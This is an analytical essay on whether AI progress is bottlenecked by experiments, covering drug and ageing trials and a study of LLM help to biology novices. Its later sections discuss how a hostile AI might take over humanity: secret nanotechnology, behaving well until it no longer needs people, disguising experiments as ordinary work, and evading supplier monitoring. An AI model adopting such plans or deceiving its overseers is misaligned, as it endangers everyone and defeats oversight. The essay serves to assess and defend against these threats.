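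Predicting what a new drug will do is much harder, because nobody in the old data took it. Such predictions work best where the biology is well understood. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers had already measured how insulin and sugar affect each other in many patients, and they still tested the pumps on people afterwards. As Kelly stressed on The Technium, any simulation fast enough to be useful leaves things out. For a new kind of drug, nobody knows in advance which omissions are safe.

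Regulators could also change the rules. Amodei says the COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genome, so nearly all the remaining time went to testing and manufacturing. Companies saved time by overlapping trial phases and building up production before they had results.

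But two months would have been too short for the main trials as designed. Pfizer and BioNTech began theirs in late July 2020 with about 43,000 people and had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. By mid-November 170 had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. Finishing sooner would have required researchers to infect volunteers deliberately or regulators to approve the vaccine before anyone knew how well it worked. Either might have been justified in a pandemic, but early approval would not have produced that knowledge any sooner.

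### Ageing

The effect of an ageing treatment on human lifespan takes decades to observe. Amodei notes that some turtles live 200 years, and that existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. But he admits in a footnote that even if scientists found a way to double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know by then that it had worked.

They wouldn't have to wait until everyone died. Suppose 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year, and a drug immediately halves that. The number of deaths a trial needs is roughly

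31 / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. For *h* = 0.5 this gives about 65 deaths, and a trial with 2,000 people would reach that number in a little over two years.

The effect of a drug that slows ageing without reversing it would be harder to detect. A person's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If people taking the drug aged at half speed from the day they started, after four years they would be biologically two years younger than the control group, and their death rate would be only 16 percent lower. Detecting this reliably would take a four-year trial with more than 40,000 people. Even then, nobody would know whether the effect would last for another 50 years.

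Amodei therefore thinks the most important need may be a reliable marker of ageing that drug developers can't improve without actually slowing ageing. Several candidates, called epigenetic clocks, estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. Researchers can check these clocks with existing data, using stored blood samples from people whose dates of death are known. But this shows only that a clock predicts death, as irregular heartbeats did, not that a drug that lowers a clock's estimate of age will postpone death.

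The clocks also give different results. In a two-year trial called CALERIE, volunteers ate about 12 percent fewer calories. One clock showed them ageing 2 to 3 percent more slowly, while two others showed no clear change. A better reasoner might build a better clock from the same samples, but before trusting it for a new kind of drug, researchers would probably have to spend many years following some people who took the drug.

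### Are trials like DNA sequencing?

The Human Genome Project is a favourite example of people removing a bottleneck, because better ways of reading DNA helped it finish early. According to *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years. The methods kept improving after the project ended, and the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022.

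Sequencing was well suited to such gains. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and laboratories can cut it into pieces and read them at the same time. They can also make the chemistry that reads each letter faster and smaller. A trial can treat many patients at once too, but nobody can speed up what happens inside each patient, so treating 365 people for a day doesn't show what a year of treatment does to one person.

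Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. This would speed up the supply of drugs, just as better machines sped up sequencing, but patients would still take as long to respond to them.

Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though sequencing and chemical screening had become enormously cheaper over the same decades. They suggested several causes, including stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on older drugs that already work well. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that predicting slightly better which drugs work in people can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.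 This supports the idea that AI will help more by choosing drug candidates well than by producing more of them.

Some parts of a trial resemble sequencing. Finding patients, signing contracts with hospitals, checking records and preparing documents for regulators all take time, but don't depend on human biology. Suppose these tasks and the gaps between phases take five of the eight years of testing, and treating and observing patients takes the other three. If AI and better rules removed all five years, and thinking took no time either, a 12-year programme would take three years, a fourfold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, all treatment and observation would have to fit into about 14 months. That may be enough for an antibiotic, but not for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy people.

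## A catastrophe scenario: new technology without trial and error

An AI that wanted to harm people would have to hide its tests, unlike a drug company, which tests its products openly. If the AI needed years of laboratory work to develop a devastating new technology, people might notice and stop it, but if it could work out the technology by reasoning alone, they might have no warning before the attack.

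titotal, the physicist who objected to the falling apple, says that a need for experiments would change a hostile AI's plan in three ways. The plan would take longer, the AI would make mistakes along the way, and each experiment would be another chance for somebody to discover it. Suppose people have a 2 percent chance of noticing any one experiment. The chance that they notice at least one of *n* is

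1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18 percent for 10 experiments, 87 percent for 100 and practically 100 percent for 1,000. If a higher intelligence needed only ten experiments instead of a thousand, as *Think Twice* suggested, a plan that people would almost certainly have discovered would have a better than 80 percent chance of staying secret.

### A plan that has to work the first time

Yudkowsky has described a scenario like this since 2008, most famously in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In it, a superintelligent AI with internet access designs molecules that form microscopic machines. It orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The first machines build better ones, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning he expects a real superintelligence to find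 something at least as effective.

*Contra EY*, a reply posted on LessWrong a week later (EY are Yudkowsky's initials), points out the unstated assumption that the AI can design all this from existing data and get it right without the trial and error that human inventors need. The laboratories in the story only fill orders, and nobody tells the AI what went wrong.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that the data needed to design nanobots without trial and error don't exist. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because manufacturers have thoroughly tested every chip on it. Nobody has tested the parts of an unbuilt molecular machine. The essay also doubts that simulation could replace these tests, because simulating matter accurately takes so much computation.

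Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same kind of argument would have led people in 2008 to call protein folding unsolvable, even for a superintelligence. Some people did tell him that, and AlphaFold 2 later solved much of the problem without being superintelligent. He added that he had only ever needed a weaker claim, because a designer can choose unusually predictable proteins and avoid the difficult ones.

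His second point, that a designer is free to choose what to build, is the better one. The designer needs only one design that works and doesn't have to predict how every other molecule would behave. The comparison with AlphaFold is weaker, because AlphaFold learned from an archive of measured structures and nothing similar exists for new kinds of machines.

### Possible in principle

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines are physically possible. They point out that living cells are already tiny factories that copy themselves, and that evolution is a poor designer because it can improve things only by small steps. They also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust. He was right that computer memory could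 shrink enormously, but more than sixty years later, a memory card whose storage element is bigger than Feynman's speck holds about a 57th as much. Engineers needed decades of experiments to get even that close to what Feynman had calculated was possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession in the supplement about a 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell. They write that a first idea for a very new and complex design "is almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". They mean that engineers can fix the problems or try another design, which is true. But engineers usually find such problems by testing, and in the 2008 scenario the AI has no opportunity to test.

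Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could develop this technology, because the work is mostly thinking and the testing need not take very long, though they don't estimate how long. titotal looked into a group that set out in the early 2000s to build molecular factories and hoped to sell them by 2030. As far as he could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational. The group had little money, so its slow progress doesn't prove that the machines are impossible, but it leaves few measurements for an AI to learn from.

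### Would it take thirty years?

*Contra EY* estimates that it would take at least 30 years before an AI no longer needed human hands. The estimate is based on the history of inventions that had little earlier work to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to build an aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass manufacture.

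These intervals are a poor measure of how much experimenting an invention needs because, as one commenter noted, they include years when few people were working on the problem or the right materials didn't exist. *Contra EY* also counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb exploded. Two other commenters made predictions they couldn't test. One agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but expected the AI to be much faster than people if people cooperated. The other doubted that humanity would survive even a year after the arrival of an AI that could plan as well as an accountant.

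*Contra EY* has a better argument about the AI's own survival. An AI runs on chips and electricity that millions of people help to supply. If it killed them before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop running. The essay also says that even highly automated factories need people to bring in materials and refit the equipment for a new product, so an AI couldn't simply hack into a factory and have it make something else.

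This would give people time, but not necessarily a warning. An AI that depended on people would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed them. *Contra EY* forecasts that people will spend decades handing over their supply chains to an AI that seems safe, and that the AI will then destroy humanity.

### How uncertainty multiplies

titotal divided Yudkowsky's plan into five tasks, from deceiving the laboratories to reaching everyone on Earth at once. He guessed that the first was fairly easy. But he put the chance that at least one of the five was beyond practical computation at more than 99 percent, meaning that no AI could get it right within a few tries and with hardly any experiments. He stressed that these were guesses, partly outside his field.

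A plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each of its steps will probably work. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 96% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% |

If an AI could try each step twice, and the two tries were independent, its chance of succeeding at each step would rise from 80 to 96 percent, and its chance of completing the whole plan would rise from 33 to 82 percent. This is why trial and error is so valuable. But each retry is an experiment that somebody might notice, and a failed first try might expose the plan.

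The steps are unlikely to be independent. They may all depend on how well the AI can model molecules. If there is an 80 percent chance that its model is good enough for every step, and otherwise every step fails, the whole plan has an 80 percent chance of success. Making one step easier can also make another harder. A simpler machine, for example, is easier to design but may be too crude to build the next one. In the worst case for the AI, each of the five steps fails in a different fifth of the possible situations, so one of them always fails. If we know only that each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the plan's chance could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

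A more careful estimate would use the probability that each step works if all the earlier ones have worked. Once an AI has built a working machine, its model of molecules is probably good, so the next step should look more likely to work than it did at the start. People who guess all five probabilities separately tend to leave out this adjustment.

### Designing for ignorance

Small errors may also grow from one step to the next. A commenter on *Making Nanobots* quotes an example from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular machines. In a chain of pool balls, each hitting the next, every collision magnifies any error in the aim. After about ten collisions, even random thermal motion would make the path unpredictable.

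But Drexler argues that engineers can often avoid such situations. Nobody can predict the swirls in a water pipe, yet the water reliably comes out of the tap. Aircraft wings stay on even though nobody understands the metal perfectly, because engineers make them stronger than their calculations require. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could likewise add safety margins and backup mechanisms to allow for whatever it didn't know.

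This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need a perfect simulation. But an engineer has to know roughly how large the errors could be before choosing a margin. Drexler himself writes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks. No such table exists for a new kind of molecular machine, and *Making Nanobots* replied that finding reliable designs would take a great deal of experimenting, as it did for the transistor.

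### Other routes

A hostile AI could compare many routes and choose the one that needed the least testing, instead of following the plan that titotal criticized. It could also pursue several at once. Three independent plans with a 33 percent chance each give a 70 percent chance that at least one works. A commenter in *For FAI*, another LessWrong discussion, reads the scenario this way, with molecular machines as one example among a dozen possible technologies. But three plans that need the same missing data will probably fail together, and running three gives people more chances to notice.

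titotal has an example of the limits of reasoning that also illustrates the weakness of his case. He asks whether an AI that had chatted with an employee for a week could guess the employee's password on the first try. If the password is the name of a childhood cat, the chat may contain no trace of it, and no amount of intelligence would help. But an AI that wanted to get past the lock could look for a fault in the software instead. titotal agreed that this would be the smarter method. His argument shows only that guessing is hard.

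He also fairly complains that if critics refute a plan and its defenders reply that a superintelligence would think of another, there is nothing left to examine. One reader compared this to a warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. If an engineer finds the boilers sound, the ship may still hit a sandbar, but the warning deserves somewhat less trust. That seems right, especially when the person giving the warning chose the boilers as the clearest example.

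Yudkowsky and Soares now rely less on the example. They say that nanotechnology isn't critical to their argument and that the main takeover scenario in their book doesn't use it. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the technologies in the book's final scenario speculative. A review in Lawfare concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled whether a hostile AI would succeed if it tried to overthrow humanity.

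An AI might also get its experiments done openly by paying for work that looked ordinary. *Making Nanobots* argues, however, that unrelated experiments would teach it very little, because it needs knowledge specific to the machines it wants to build. This argument is convincing for an AI used to study crop yields, for example, but less so for one asked to design new molecules, because the legitimate work and the hostile plan might need much the same data. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

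### Catastrophes that need no new science

The dispute about experiments concerns new technology, but an AI could also cause a catastrophe with nuclear weapons, which already exist, or with a pandemic, which doesn't require molecular machines. *Making Nanobots* says there are probably much easier ways to kill everyone, though most would leave the AI without power or chips. That drawback would do little to deter an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or people who use an AI and don't care whether anyone survives.

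*Contra EY* divides these other routes into those that need a lot of testing and those that people could already carry out without an AI. It concludes that AI would only somewhat increase the risk from the second group. One commenter objected that a government openly trying to bring about such a disaster would worry him far more than "somewhat", and that an AI might be harder to catch than a government.

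The need for experiments therefore delays threats that require new knowledge, but not those that rely on existing knowledge. For the second kind, how much AI helps people use that knowledge matters more. A beginner who has read the textbook still needs practice in the laboratory, even when the work requires no new science.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help with this. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble a procedure from virus research.

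The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped a little. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. The people with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

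Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it. The people who used the models most didn't do better than the others at growing cells. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner couldn't recognise as wrong.

The trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. Hong's group had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes the trial became much less sensitive. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

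The trial also provides little evidence about models released since then, or about people who have learned to use them well, since participants got four hours of training with language models. Experts might benefit more than beginners because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes, though they also need less help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do the tasks separately, so success in the trial doesn't show that someone could complete a whole project alone.

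### Watching laboratories and suppliers

If a hostile AI would need many experiments, watching for them could be one of the best defences. titotal calls such monitoring a potentially crucial cause and suggests using other powerful AI systems to help. *Making Nanobots* suggests a worldwide warning system for the technologies an AI would need to take over, and says it may be unwise for now to use AI in biotechnology laboratories at all. Keeping AI out of these laboratories would mean giving up much of the help with proteins and drugs that other researchers hope for.

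Such a system would have to find a few hostile orders among many harmless ones. Suppose a million customers place orders with suppliers, and ten of them work for a hostile AI. A screening program flags 90 percent of the hostile orders and 1 percent of the others. After one order from each customer, it has flagged 9 hostile customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged customer has about a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile. If every customer orders three times, a customer flagged all three times has an 88 percent chance of being hostile.

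That calculation assumes that innocent customers trigger the alarm at random. In practice, a scientist doing unusual but harmless research might trigger it every time, so someone would still have to investigate. But the calculation shows why a plan with many experiments is much easier to detect than a plan with one.

If Yudkowsky is right, the AI may place only one order. Screening orders would still be useful, because the AI has to get its ingredients from somebody. But the supplier would have to recognise the danger of an unprecedented design without waiting for a pattern across several orders. On this view, people can't count on laboratories for a warning and have to prevent the danger before anyone builds such an AI.

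Neither kind of monitoring would detect a plan that relied on existing weapons, so governments would have to guard those weapons whichever side is right about the need for experiments.

*Making Nanobots* predicts that its argument will weaken as factories and robots need fewer people. Closed-loop laboratories already have fewer technicians who might notice something odd. But they can record every experiment automatically, and inspectors could check those records if the AI choosing the experiments cannot change them.
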